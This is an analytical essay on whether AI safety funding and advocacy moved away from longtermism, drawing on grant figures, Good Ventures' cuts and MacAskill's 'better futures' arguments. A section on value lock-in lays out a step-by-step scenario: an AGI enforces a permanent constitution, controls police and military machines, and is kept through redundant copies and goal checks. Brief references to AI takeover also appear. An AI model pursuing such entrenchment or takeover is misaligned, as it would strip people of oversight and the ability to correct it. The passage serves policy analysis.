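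Shulman and Thornley published their argument openly, in a book called *Essays on Longtermism*, and they propose that longtermists follow the same rule in private as in public. A funder that removed the word "longtermism" from its website but kept choosing grants on longtermist grounds would be lying if it told an official that it had no special interest in the far future. Removing the word isn't a lie, but it makes the official less likely to ask about that interest.

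The hardest case is a campaigner who talks about jobs in order to prevent extinction. Most such campaigners probably do believe that AI will take people's jobs. But they often ask for a pause until AI is safe, and a safe system could still take those jobs. If it did, a campaigner whose real concern was extinction would have achieved their aim, while the people who marched for their jobs would have lost them. Asking for something that protects workers directly, such as a guaranteed income for those whom AI displaces, avoids this problem but loses most of the benefit for preventing extinction.

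So this campaigner should volunteer the other reason, as some already do. Sherman openly describes worries about data centres and chatbots as indirect ways into the subject of extinction, and PauseAI's article about jobs goes on to discuss human extinction at length. PauseAI's petition with WeMove Europe leaves extinction out, but it warns that AI systems are escaping human control. That is close to what PauseAI fears, so people who signed it were not badly misled. A leaflet that mentioned only redundancies and asked for signatures on a treaty to ban superintelligence would mislead people who signed.

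## Did funding and priorities change, or only the language?

A funder's grants are better evidence of its priorities than the language on its website. If only the language changed, funders should have kept supporting similar work in similar proportions. If their priorities changed too, money should have moved from projects that only a longtermist would fund to projects that people alive today would value.

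Most AI safety grants don't show whether priorities changed or only the language, because research on keeping AI under control appeals both to longtermists and to people focused on the present generation. Funding for refuges and far-future research is more revealing because it makes little sense without longtermism. Funding for bednets is also revealing, since few longtermists would put them first. Priorities may also have changed for reasons unrelated to moral philosophy, such as the loss of FTX's money, faster progress in AI, or donors' worries about their reputations.

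### Coefficient Giving's record

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so its grants matter most. The table draws on Alexander Berger's annual reviews, starting with *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023), and on Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The last column uses outside counts of public grants, from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* for 2023 and 2024 and from *AI safety funder bulletin* for 2025.

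| Year | All causes | AI research, security and field-building | Technical AI safety research alone | Biosecurity | Outsiders' count for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $400 million | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | Over $650 million | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | Over $750 million | – | – | – | $46 million |
| 2024 | – | $168 million | $46 million | $30 million | $64 million |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | $351 million | $157 million | $65 million | About $400 million |
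| 2026 | – | On track for over $1 billion | – | Over $150 million by about September | – |

The table has no AI figures for 2021 or 2022, and the later ones may leave out grants for policy work. The two totals for 2024, $168 million and $64 million, differ partly because the outsider used a narrower definition of AI safety, and perhaps also because Coefficient Giving's public database generally omits money the organisation directs for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the 2024 total. Berger (2025) warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's work.

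Funding grew quickly both before and after the portfolio was renamed. Grants for catastrophic risks rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, when the portfolio was still called "longtermist". They grew little in 2023, the year it was renamed, but AI spending is now set to rise about sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

Up to 2022, about 30% of the funder's money went to longtermist areas. In 2025, AI and biosecurity together received $416 million, roughly 40% of the total, so these causes got a larger share after the funder stopped calling them longtermist. Their combined funding doubled between 2024 and 2025, but biosecurity's share of it barely changed, from 15% to 16%.

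Many organisations also received grants both before and after the language changed. Berger's review of 2022 mentions Redwood Research, for work on aligning AI, and BlueDot Impact, whose courses came under community growth "with a focus on longtermism". Two years later BlueDot's courses came under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Other large grants in 2026 include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A longtermist in 2022 could have approved all of these grants, as could someone who cared only about people alive today.

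All this is close to what we would expect if only the language had changed. However, technical research's share of the AI money rose from 27% in 2024 to 45% in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that more capable models had made safety ideas easier to test by experiment, so by early 2025 researchers had promising approaches but lacked money and colleagues. That reason would persuade a longtermist as easily as anyone else.

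When Coefficient Giving renamed its AI programme in October 2025, it said it was not changing how it prioritised or evaluated grants, and the figures are consistent with that. But the funder had already dropped its longtermist test for grants before the renaming, and the published totals are too coarse to show whether this led staff to reject anything they would once have approved.

A little new money is also available for problems that a strict longtermist would probably rank low. In 2026 the funder invited proposals on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), it expected to spend $10–30 million on research, policy and putting ideas into practice, but not on building new medical AI tools. That is 1–3% of its expected AI safety spending this year.

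### Why more money went to catastrophic risks

*Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) describes how the funder decided to spend more on catastrophic risks. Its available assets had fallen by about half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz held so much Meta stock. Staff began an internal review at the end of that year.

A funder with less money has to demand more from each grant. Berger expected this to affect global health most, because its projects do similar amounts of good per dollar, while projects on catastrophic risks vary much more. Suppose ten health projects each do 10 to 12 units of good per dollar, and ten catastrophic-risk projects range from 1 unit to 100. Raising the standard from 10 to 13 rules out every health project but few of the catastrophic-risk projects.

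The loss of the FTX Future Fund affected funding more directly. The fund had given about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, by an outside count, but Coefficient Giving had expected it to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to work on catastrophic risks. Its collapse cut the funding Coefficient Giving expected for that work by more than half. Coefficient Giving usually assumes that each doubling of a field's funding does equal good, and on that assumption the next dollar became more than twice as valuable.

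The review concluded that extra money should go to catastrophic risks if staff could find good enough projects, and the funder planned to roughly double that spending over the next few years. It also cut its donations to GiveWell's charities from $350 million in 2022 to a planned $100 million a year.

While AI safety advocates were starting to talk about people alive today, the field's main funder cut by more than two-thirds its support for some of the cheapest known ways of saving those people's lives. This doesn't show that anyone was insincere. The funder maintained or increased spending on its own health programmes and has since allocated $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. On some of the estimates discussed earlier, AI safety is also more cost-effective than bednets even if only the living count. But a turn towards the present generation doesn't explain the cut. A fall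 in the stock market and the loss of another donor would have been reasons to reconsider the funding regardless of one's views about future people.

AI progress was the other main influence. Berger had come to expect more transformative results from AI, so he thought it more important to avoid bad ones. He also wrote in his review that the funder renamed its longtermist portfolio to better reflect the view that AI and biological risks "aren't only 'long-term' issues". The funder's page about its portfolios gave no reason for the new name.

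FTX's collapse also made the funder more cautious. Berger wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending on catastrophic risks in the FTX era, and the funder raised the standard for those grants and kept it high. It was also short of staff, because the number of people working on this portfolio had only doubled while grants rose sevenfold. Berger later thought that the roughly $50 million spent on technical AI safety in 2024 was too little. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointing results from earlier grants. He also thought the funder had been slow to see that better AI was making the research more useful.

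In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By about September it was on track to nearly triple, and in August alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The head of its work on AI and biosecurity gave two reasons, shorter timelines and a possible wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so funding them now would help them use larger sums well in two years. The same official thought that most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer to arrive.

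FTX's collapse helps explain the decision to spend more, but faster AI progress better explains the surge in spending in 2025 and 2026. The new vocabulary appeared at least a year before the surge, and the funder did not give it as a reason for the surge.

Some of the older moral reasoning also seems to survive inside the organisation. In his March 2026 letter, Berger still mentions budget decisions "across worldviews", the funder's term for the moral outlooks behind its longtermist and global health portfolios. After the cuts, its global health grants had to provide roughly one extra year of healthy life for every $50. A funder that counted only living people could hold its AI grants to the same standard. In his review, Berger describes a separate standard for catastrophic risks, which suggests that the funder still doesn't see the two kinds of work as competing ways to help the same people.

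### Funders that kept longtermist names

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund are a useful comparison because they kept their longtermist names while other funders changed theirs. The 2023 and 2024 figures below cover AI safety and come from the outside count. Most later figures come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose compiler describes many of them as best guesses.

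| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | $13 million | $35 million (all grants) | $20–40 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million | $4 million | About $3 million | Closed in August |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | Under $30 million | Over $60 million | About $350 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | – | – | $30 million | $100 million |
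| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | None | About $250 million |

The investor Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, including the $34.92 million reported in the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The fund has a strongly longtermist mission, the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and most of its money goes to reducing existential risk from AI. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, certificates for data centres, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, which were also very popular with voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll. In 2025 applicants could also ask to be considered in separate "Freedom" and "Fairness" tracks, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

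According to the outside count, the Long-Term Future Fund had already moved towards AI under its old name. AI safety received about half of all the money the fund had given since 2017, but about three-quarters of what it gave in 2024 ($4 million of $5.4 million). If a funder with "long-term" in its name and one without it both give mostly to AI safety, the name probably has little effect on which causes get the money.

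The change in language might affect how much money a funder can raise. Longview dropped the word "longtermism" from the name of its public fund in 2023, and the money Longview directs has since grown far faster than that of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which kept their names. But Tallinn provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, and the Long-Term Future Fund made small grants that took a lot of staff time. Longview mainly advises very rich donors, who might have given more anyway as AI advanced. The comparison can't separate the effect of language from these differences.

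The 2026 estimate for Longview is also shaky. Longview's website reported that it had directed $89 million by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June, and the bulletin's compiler doubled the difference to get a full-year figure. An outsider would struggle to check what the money bought. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the private fund of that name supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, with work ranging from engineering to advocacy. Longview offers the full report to people considering a donation of more than $100,000.

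### New donors with their own priorities

The bulletin's estimates add up to roughly $550 million for AI safety in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three-quarters to a little over half, so other donors' priorities matter more than before.

The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It plans to give $1 billion across all causes this year. The bulletin's figure of $250 million for AI safety is an estimate based on the $130 million the foundation had announced. The foundation's programme on AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Few longtermists would have made the last of these a high priority in 2022, but it matters a great deal to parents. New funders can therefore shift the field's priorities towards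 people alive today even if none of the older funders changes its own.

The AI companies' earlier joint effort was much smaller. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023 with several philanthropic partners, including the Packard Foundation, a large American funder. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* also lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of leading scientists from around the world. The foundation filed the second grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Established foundations can evidently fund AI safety without longtermism, but these sums are tiny compared with Coefficient Giving's.

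Employees of AI companies may become much more important donors. Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to lead to a surge in philanthropy, though it doesn't know how large the surge will be or when it will come. The bulletin lists funders but not the people whose money they distribute, so it doesn't show how much already comes from company staff. If staff give through Longview or Coefficient Giving, those advisers' priorities will shape their gifts, but the donors may also have strong opinions of their own.

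### What Good Ventures stopped funding

The clearest case of a funder giving up work came in 2024, when Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grants and would not enter new causes for the time being. It said that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more "bought in" to. Good Ventures made the decision itself, with recommendations from Coefficient Giving's staff as background, and admitted that it was probably leaving valuable opportunities behind.

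Good Ventures did not list the areas in its announcement. In *Linkpost*, the EA Forum thread about the decision, a commenter named wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds and gene editing. Other sources confirm some of these:

- **Wild animals:** *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* reports that Good Ventures would no longer allow Coefficient Giving to fund this work.
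- **Invertebrates:** Rethink Priorities, whose research on shrimp and insects had depended on the money, described the withdrawal in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*.
- **Digital minds:** Coefficient Giving's staff had wanted to explore whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, and Good Ventures declined to pay for it. So this was mainly a refusal to enter a new area, although Rethink Priorities guessed that it had lost significant funding for such research too.
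- **Gene editing:** The thread offers only the commenter's word, and the commenter wasn't sure whether it included gene editing in people.

The refusal to fund work on digital minds looks like a retreat from longtermism, since most of those minds don't exist yet. The withdrawal from shrimp and wild animals doesn't, because those animals suffer now, and a foundation that had come to care only about the present would have had good reason to keep funding work on shrimp.

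Strangeness better describes what these areas have in common, and Moskovitz's explanation partly supports this. He wrote in the thread that Good Ventures had cut areas where its conviction was low and the potential for pain was high. He thought research on digital minds encouraged people to believe that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He also thought this work harmed the whole effective altruism movement. But he called "PR risk" too narrow a description, since every area also took energy, attention and political influence. He had also thought about insects for a long time without becoming convinced that they should come before chickens, cows and pigs.

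Oliver Habryka, whose organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong, made the main objection. He suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that the donors didn't value the work, and complained that Good Ventures had blacklisted a whole community. Moskovitz conceded that the cuts used "broad strokes", because he couldn't know every grantee and still felt responsible for what they did. He wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," even if supporting it seemed likely to do good overall.

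Habryka argued that this would backfire. He said that strange-looking research had drawn donors such as Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin into the field, and that anyone trying to control AI systems needs to know whether those systems matter morally. Moskovitz doubted that such donors depended on his support for odd projects, and thought a more conventional movement might have attracted a larger coalition.

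Another commenter pointed out that most hostile press coverage had been about AI extinction risk and FTX, while the areas Good Ventures left had attracted little. If reputation had been the only concern, AI safety would have been the obvious cut. Instead, Moskovitz said it deserved more of his limited attention. He seems to have been willing to accept embarrassment only for causes he believed in.

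An earlier embarrassment may have contributed. Coefficient Giving had helped buy Wytham Abbey, a venue near Oxford for conferences on catastrophic risks, when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful. Critics mocked it as an effective altruist castle. Berger regretted not objecting and resolved to set a higher standard for anything that might look extravagant. By March 2024, a few months before Good Ventures announced its cuts, he had asked the owners to sell it.

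The change in priorities was real but small. Even 5% of everything Coefficient Giving directed in 2023 would be less than $40 million. Good Ventures also reversed part of the change. In October 2025, Berger reported that it was open again to recommendations on digital minds and would consider conservative AI policy work and research on humanity's broad future case by case. Other donors had filled some of the gap. The Navigation Fund committed to replace money for wild animal and insect welfare through 2026, Macroscopic Ventures lists AI welfare among its interests, and Longview runs a Digital Minds Fund.

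### 80,000 Hours and the reaction

Career advice also directs resources, because it affects where people work. 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to focus on the arrival of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It had long given existential risks more weight than the rest of the movement did, but it had also helped people choose between very different causes. One employee explained that the website no longer reflected the possibility that such AI would arrive soon, and that because the team was so small, it had to devote its new writing to fixing this.

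Some of the strongest criticism came from people who shared the organisation's concern about AI. One critic, who worked on AI full-time and was mostly persuaded of strong longtermism, was still disappointed. This critic thought it was too uncertain which cause was best for a central organisation to back only one, and that putting existential risk above everything else required longtermism or something like it. An organisation that writes only about AI may also never reach people like the roughly 30% of effective altruists who said in a survey that they would not have become involved if the movement hadn't focused on the cause they cared about most.

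The employee replied that the charity expected to lose some readers but hoped to reach others, including older people and those who respond to urgency. The employee thought the dangers were high enough to justify the focus without relying entirely on tiny probabilities, but added that the argument might require "caring some about potential future beings". So at least one person at the charity was unsure that concern for living people was enough to justify the focus.

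A supporter of pausing AI disagreed and offered a rough calculation. If a few billion dollars a year could secure a pause, eight billion people would gain a year of life for less than a dollar each. This assumes that the money would secure the pause and that everyone would otherwise die that year. The critic, like Thornley, thought that a donor's next dollar might do more good elsewhere if only people alive today count.

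The decision shows that more than language changed. Shorter timelines explain it better than a new moral outlook, because a longtermist and a person worried about their own family would both give AI more attention if they expected it sooner. The charity had recently given more prominence to factory farming and war between great powers, which the critic welcomed as a move away from the narrow longtermism of the FTX years. Its new focus took it back towards a single cause, now mainly on grounds of urgency.

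### Power concentration ranks high but gets little money

Longtermists have changed which dangers they emphasise. Many now worry about a small group using AI to gain extreme and lasting power, a disaster that most people might survive. MacAskill estimated in 2026 that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still devote ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, to AI safety as to this problem. If the same ratio held for the bulletin's $1.8 billion, work on power concentration would receive between $18 million and $180 million this year.

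In February MacAskill had surveyed people at a meeting on existential security, asking where they would put a highly capable person who could work on anything. They ranked power concentration first and misaligned AI second. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they probably weren't representative. But their ranking differs greatly from how the field spends its money.

Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving thinkers on large questions of AI strategy, left during 2025. In his letter, Berger welcomed that organisations such as Forethought could now house this kind of research, and said his own organisation needed people who could turn it into plans for grants. Without such plans, a funder can have little to spend money on even when it agrees that a problem is important.

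An unequal split isn't necessarily a mistake. Alignment researchers need expensive computing power, and Coefficient Giving has been encouraging them to buy more. A historian or lawyer studying how people seize power mostly needs a salary, so ten times as much money for alignment could pay for far fewer than ten times as many researchers. But MacAskill's estimate includes labour as well as money, so computing costs can explain only part of the gap.

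## Which questions lose out when the goal is the survival of people alive today?

MacAskill worried in 2022 that advocates would neglect dangers like power concentration. In his reply to Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he advised people to promote their goals rather than the means they currently favour, because the best means can change. For example, some environmentalists campaigned to stop nuclear power in the 1970s, and he thought the movement had learned to hate one of the best clean technologies. Similarly, people who eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which makes many more animals suffer for the same amount of meat.

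MacAskill predicted three problems if advocates talked only about survival. They would overlook futures in which AI does what its makers want but makes bad values permanent. Some people who care only about people alive today would conclude that aligned AI should come sooner because it offered them so much. And if AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear for their lives would gradually leave, and the advocates who recruited them would look foolish.

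### What has happened since 2022

Nobody has been able to test the prediction about a slowdown, because AI progress has not slowed. In November 2026 James Tillman wrote in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation MacAskill co-founded, that progress had probably sped up because models can now use much more computing power on each task. The prediction could still come true if campaigners win a long pause. The pause would reduce the danger to people now alive, so supporters who joined because of that danger would have less reason to keep defending the pause.

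Some philosophers and technologists now favour faster AI out of concern for the living, as MacAskill worried would happen. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today. He calculates that if superintelligence raised their average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would lengthen the average life unless the chance of it killing everyone was above 97%. After allowing for safety research, dislike of risk and other complications, he finds that it is often best to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

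Campaigners treat Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction as a reason to stop. In Bostrom's model, it is a reason to wait only if waiting lowers the risk fast enough. The model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which is what an average of 40 remaining years implies if the death rate is constant. Ignoring differences in the quality of life and any preference for earlier benefits, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 10% to below about 7.7%:

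0.975 × (1 − 0.077) = 0.90

But Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to about 9.3%. A short pause therefore does living people about a third of the harm his model implies. That is still some harm, whereas his 2003 argument about all possible future lives would justify waiting millions of years for a one-percentage-point cut in risk.

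Bostrom has not abandoned that older argument. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he wrote that he had meant to include a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but had set it aside for future work that "might never get done". He also objected to readers who took him to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable. Others have drawn stronger conclusions from the interests of people alive today. One commenter on his paper argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. In 2023, someone replying to Barnes suggested that speeding up AI might be better than reducing its risks for anyone who cares only about experiences continuous with the ones people have now.

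The public has mostly drawn the opposite conclusion. Campaigners who warn people that AI endangers their own families call for a pause or a ban, and the AI Policy Institute's poll found strong support for keeping AI under control. MacAskill had expected support for faster AI to come mainly from people who thought the risk was small compared with the benefits, a view he said was already common in Silicon Valley.

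The evidence is mixed on whether the question of lasting bad values loses out. Governments test whether AI models help with weapons and hacking, and few campaign texts mention permanent bad government, although the Pro-Human declaration opposes "societal lock-in". Longtermists have become more interested in the problem. In 2022 Nanda doubted that spreading better values would matter if transformative AI was less than 20 years away, and asked whether MacAskill thought it would affect the values that people built into the AI. MacAskill has since argued that choices made around the arrival of advanced AI could shape the future for as long as civilisation lasts.

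### The arithmetic of better futures

Barnes gave a simple version of the argument in 2023. Preventing extinction might raise the future from 0% to 1% of its potential value. Turning that acceptable future into a great one would add the other 99%, which is 99 times as much.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, develops this idea in a series of essays, some of them written with the philosopher Fin Moorhouse. The project had taken about eight years, according to its announcement, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025). It uses a simple formula:

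value of the future = chance of survival × value of the future if we survive

"Survival" here means avoiding any catastrophe this century that would make the future almost worthless. MacAskill measures value against a "best feasible future", one that is better than 99.99% of the futures we might get. In his example, we have an 80% chance of survival, and the future if we survive is worth 10% of the best one. Guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), 36 times as much.

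The result depends heavily on how good the future is likely to be if we survive. The last row of the table adds an optimistic case that MacAskill does not use.

| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from making the surviving future the best feasible | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
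| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |

Nobody can guarantee survival or a good future, so small improvements matter more to a donor than complete solutions. In MacAskill's example, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1% of the best future's value, and raising the quality of the surviving future by one point adds 0.8%. Survival is still the better cause if the same money would raise its chance by more than eight times as many points as it would raise quality.

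Work on survival may also tend to save worlds with worse futures than average. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives an example in which we are equally likely to be in a well-run world, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% if it survives, or a badly run one, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, so the expected value of the future they saved is only 1.9%, compared with an average of 10%.

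All this assumes that most value lies in the far future, that the future is good on balance, and that the best futures are enormously better than merely pleasant ones. MacAskill thinks a world like ours, without its worst flaws and with plenty of everything we now want, might achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. For someone who thinks such a world would contain most of what matters, something like the last row applies, and survival is the bigger problem.

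In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026) on the EA Forum, Moorhouse conceded that the percentages can mislead. A future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be far better than the world today, and all the joy in it would be real. People alive today would be delighted with such a future, even though it scores almost nothing on MacAskill's scale, and that is one reason they are unlikely to demand much more.

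### Do early choices wash out?

Better-futures work also depends on today's choices having lasting effects that we can predict. The usual objection is that most effects "wash out" as later events overwhelm them over time. Many longtermists make an exception for extinction because it is permanent.

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel argues that we cannot justifiably believe that anything we do now will have a noticeable good influence a billion years from now. He says we have no sound basis for guessing which actions are likelier to turn out well over such a period, even when the choice concerns nuclear war or human extinction. He also argues that every action has some chance of causing infinitely many good and bad effects, which would overwhelm any finite benefit. If he is right, the longtermist arguments for survival and for better futures both fail,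 but the argument for survival based on people alive today is unaffected.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill's answer to the objection, argues that history has been so changeable partly because rulers die, cannot choose their successors' values and face new technologies they did not expect. Advanced AI could remove all three obstacles. Suppose one power came to dominate the world and wanted its constitution to last forever:

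1. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution.
2. It puts the AGI in charge of police and military machines, which stop anyone from building forces loyal to somebody else.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions have kept the same goals.

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) works out this argument in detail and concludes that such institutions could probably pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. MacAskill adds that rulers might live indefinitely, or design a population that approves of them and never rebels.

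He also denies that extinction is a special case. If humans died out but other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 25% chance that nobody replaced us. If the replacements were on average as good as we are, preventing human extinction would then be worth 75% less to a longtermist than it first appears. The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the replacement would be, because the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own.

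The permanent constitution scenario is a good reply to people who think nothing can last, although nobody has built an AI that could enforce one. It is a weaker reply to Schwitzgebel, who doubts that we can tell which lasting effects would be good. MacAskill's best example of a lasting effect we can judge is dictatorship. He thinks the people most likely to seize control of the world are more likely than average to be sadistic or narcissistic, so we have some reason to expect their permanent rule to be bad. It is much harder to predict whether a future shaped by an American-led alliance would be better in a million years than one shaped by China.

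*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a critical review of his 2022 book, objects that he confuses two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid change, or competition between many groups could gradually leave only the values that spread best. Stopping a would-be dictator would not prevent the second outcome.

### What concern for the living can justify

*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argues that work on better futures, unlike work on existential risk, probably needs longtermism. Moorhouse, by contrast, said that longtermism is "rarely a crux" when he chooses between the subjects Forethought studies, because those subjects could matter enormously within our lifetimes.

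Concern for people alive today provides much of the reason to care who governs after advanced AI. Soldiers and officials can now refuse to take part in a coup, but a small group with obedient AI systems might not need their cooperation. The victims of such a coup would be people alive today, so governments have ordinary reasons to prevent it. Forethought points out that many people work on the risk of autocracy but very few on AI-enabled military coups.

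Concern for people alive today gives less reason to build institutions that would outlast them. One commenter on Alexander's essay noted that a longtermist wants existential risk to fall to a permanently low level, while someone concerned with the living only needs it to be low during their lifetimes. That person would have little reason to support an international body that was expensive to set up and mainly useful in the 23rd century, or to oppose a ruler who treated everyone now alive generously but left later generations with no say.

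**Lasting lock-in of values.** People alive today have good reason to resist a regime that would oppress them, whether or not it lasts, but less reason to resist making their own values permanent. Most people like the morality they already have, and if they could design their descendants to share it, its mistakes might never be corrected. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations whose beliefs their elders haven't chosen. He recommends keeping options open, for example by making explicitly temporary commitments.

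Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespans complicate this. If people now alive could live that long, even a selfish person would have a reason to care who governs in the year 3000. MacAskill notes that they would also have a stronger reason to seize and keep power, because they could enjoy it for longer.

**The interests of digital minds.** An argument about the present generation could include AI systems that exist today if they can suffer, which would justify research into whether they can. But almost all the digital minds that might ever exist have not been created yet. The person-affecting view can include those that companies will create whatever we do, but an argument limited to people alive today can't. That argument also excludes minds whose creation depends on our choice, even if there might be trillions of them and their lives might be miserable.

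Living people's interests may even conflict with those of digital minds. Forethought warns that people might want to deny AI systems any welfare rights for selfish reasons. Bostrom leaves digital minds and other considerations he calls "arcane" out of his timing paper, though he thinks they are relevant and important. The Pro-Human declaration says companies should avoid designing systems that deserve legal personhood. That would prevent some of the conflict but would not help a system that turned out to have feelings by accident.

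**The use of space.** Some questions about space concern national security, so they matter even to people who don't care about future generations. In a November 2026 podcast episode, Forethought's researchers discussed the possibility that SpaceX's Starship rocket will give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. They asked whether the country could use that lead to shut rivals out of space, and whether weapons in orbit could undermine nuclear deterrence.

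MacAskill argues that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way would take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output, so settlement could begin surprisingly soon after an explosion in AI capabilities. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first might keep them forever. Allocating them by "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

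Dividing up distant star systems fairly would benefit hardly anyone alive today, so it is hard to defend work on this question by appealing to their interests. Moorhouse also acknowledged a practical difficulty, agreeing with a reader that we should not expect binding space treaties to hold, although he thought there were other ways to influence policy. He did not think space governance should be effective altruism's next big cause.

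### Have longtermists neglected these questions too?

One longtermist observed on the EA Forum in 2026 that other longtermists now seem to worry less about extinction than they did a decade ago, and more about dangers such as extreme power concentration. The writer had found little public discussion explaining the change, so they asked around. People said that AI systems understand human goals better than many researchers had feared, which makes an AI with alien goals seem less likely. They also thought that AI might advance slowly enough for a few people to plan to seize control of it, but too quickly for governments to adapt. And they thought American political institutions were in worse shape than they had expected.

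The writer suspected that some of the reasons had little to do with evidence. More people now want superintelligent AI to arrive safely, many of them do not care about the very distant future, and they find power concentration more plausible than extinction. If so, trying to build a wider coalition drew attention to power concentration, one of the dangers that MacAskill had expected a survival message to obscure.

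MacAskill replied that AI safety had never mainly been about extinction. He put the chance that something by 2100 permanently stops Earth-originating life from spreading to the stars at below 1%, and the chance of an event that meaningfully changes civilisation's long-term value at above 50%. He thinks our species will probably survive past 2100 even if AI disempowers humanity. Another commenter thought there were compelling arguments that extinction would be the most likely result. The survival of the species is little comfort to someone who counts only people alive today, because it could survive even if all but a few thousand of them died.

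The 16 people who answered MacAskill's February survey ranked nine causes. Behind power concentration and misaligned AI, the effects of AI on how people form beliefs and make decisions tied for third with post-AGI governance, followed by:

- biological risk (fifth)
- the character of AI systems (sixth)
- AI wellbeing and rights (seventh)
- acausal trade, meaning cooperation with distant agents whom we can never contact (eighth)
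- space governance (ninth)

The question asked where to put one extra person, so someone could rank power concentration above misaligned AI because fewer people already work on it, even if they thought misaligned AI was more dangerous. The results also suggest that the new language is not the only reason some questions get little attention. Digital minds and space ranked near the bottom even among people at a meeting about existential security, while power concentration, which is much easier to defend by appealing to people alive today, ranked first.

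Forethought gives a reason to expect the neglect to continue. Americans should be willing to pay enormous sums to reduce the risk that they all die, as Shulman and Thornley's calculations also suggest, and they may spend some of that money as they come to believe in the danger. There is no similar demand for putting distant resources to their best use or giving AI systems the right legal protections. A longtermist might decide to work on those problems because nobody else will. But the lack of demand also makes the work harder, because it is easier to tell people about a threat to their lives than to persuade them to care about something new.

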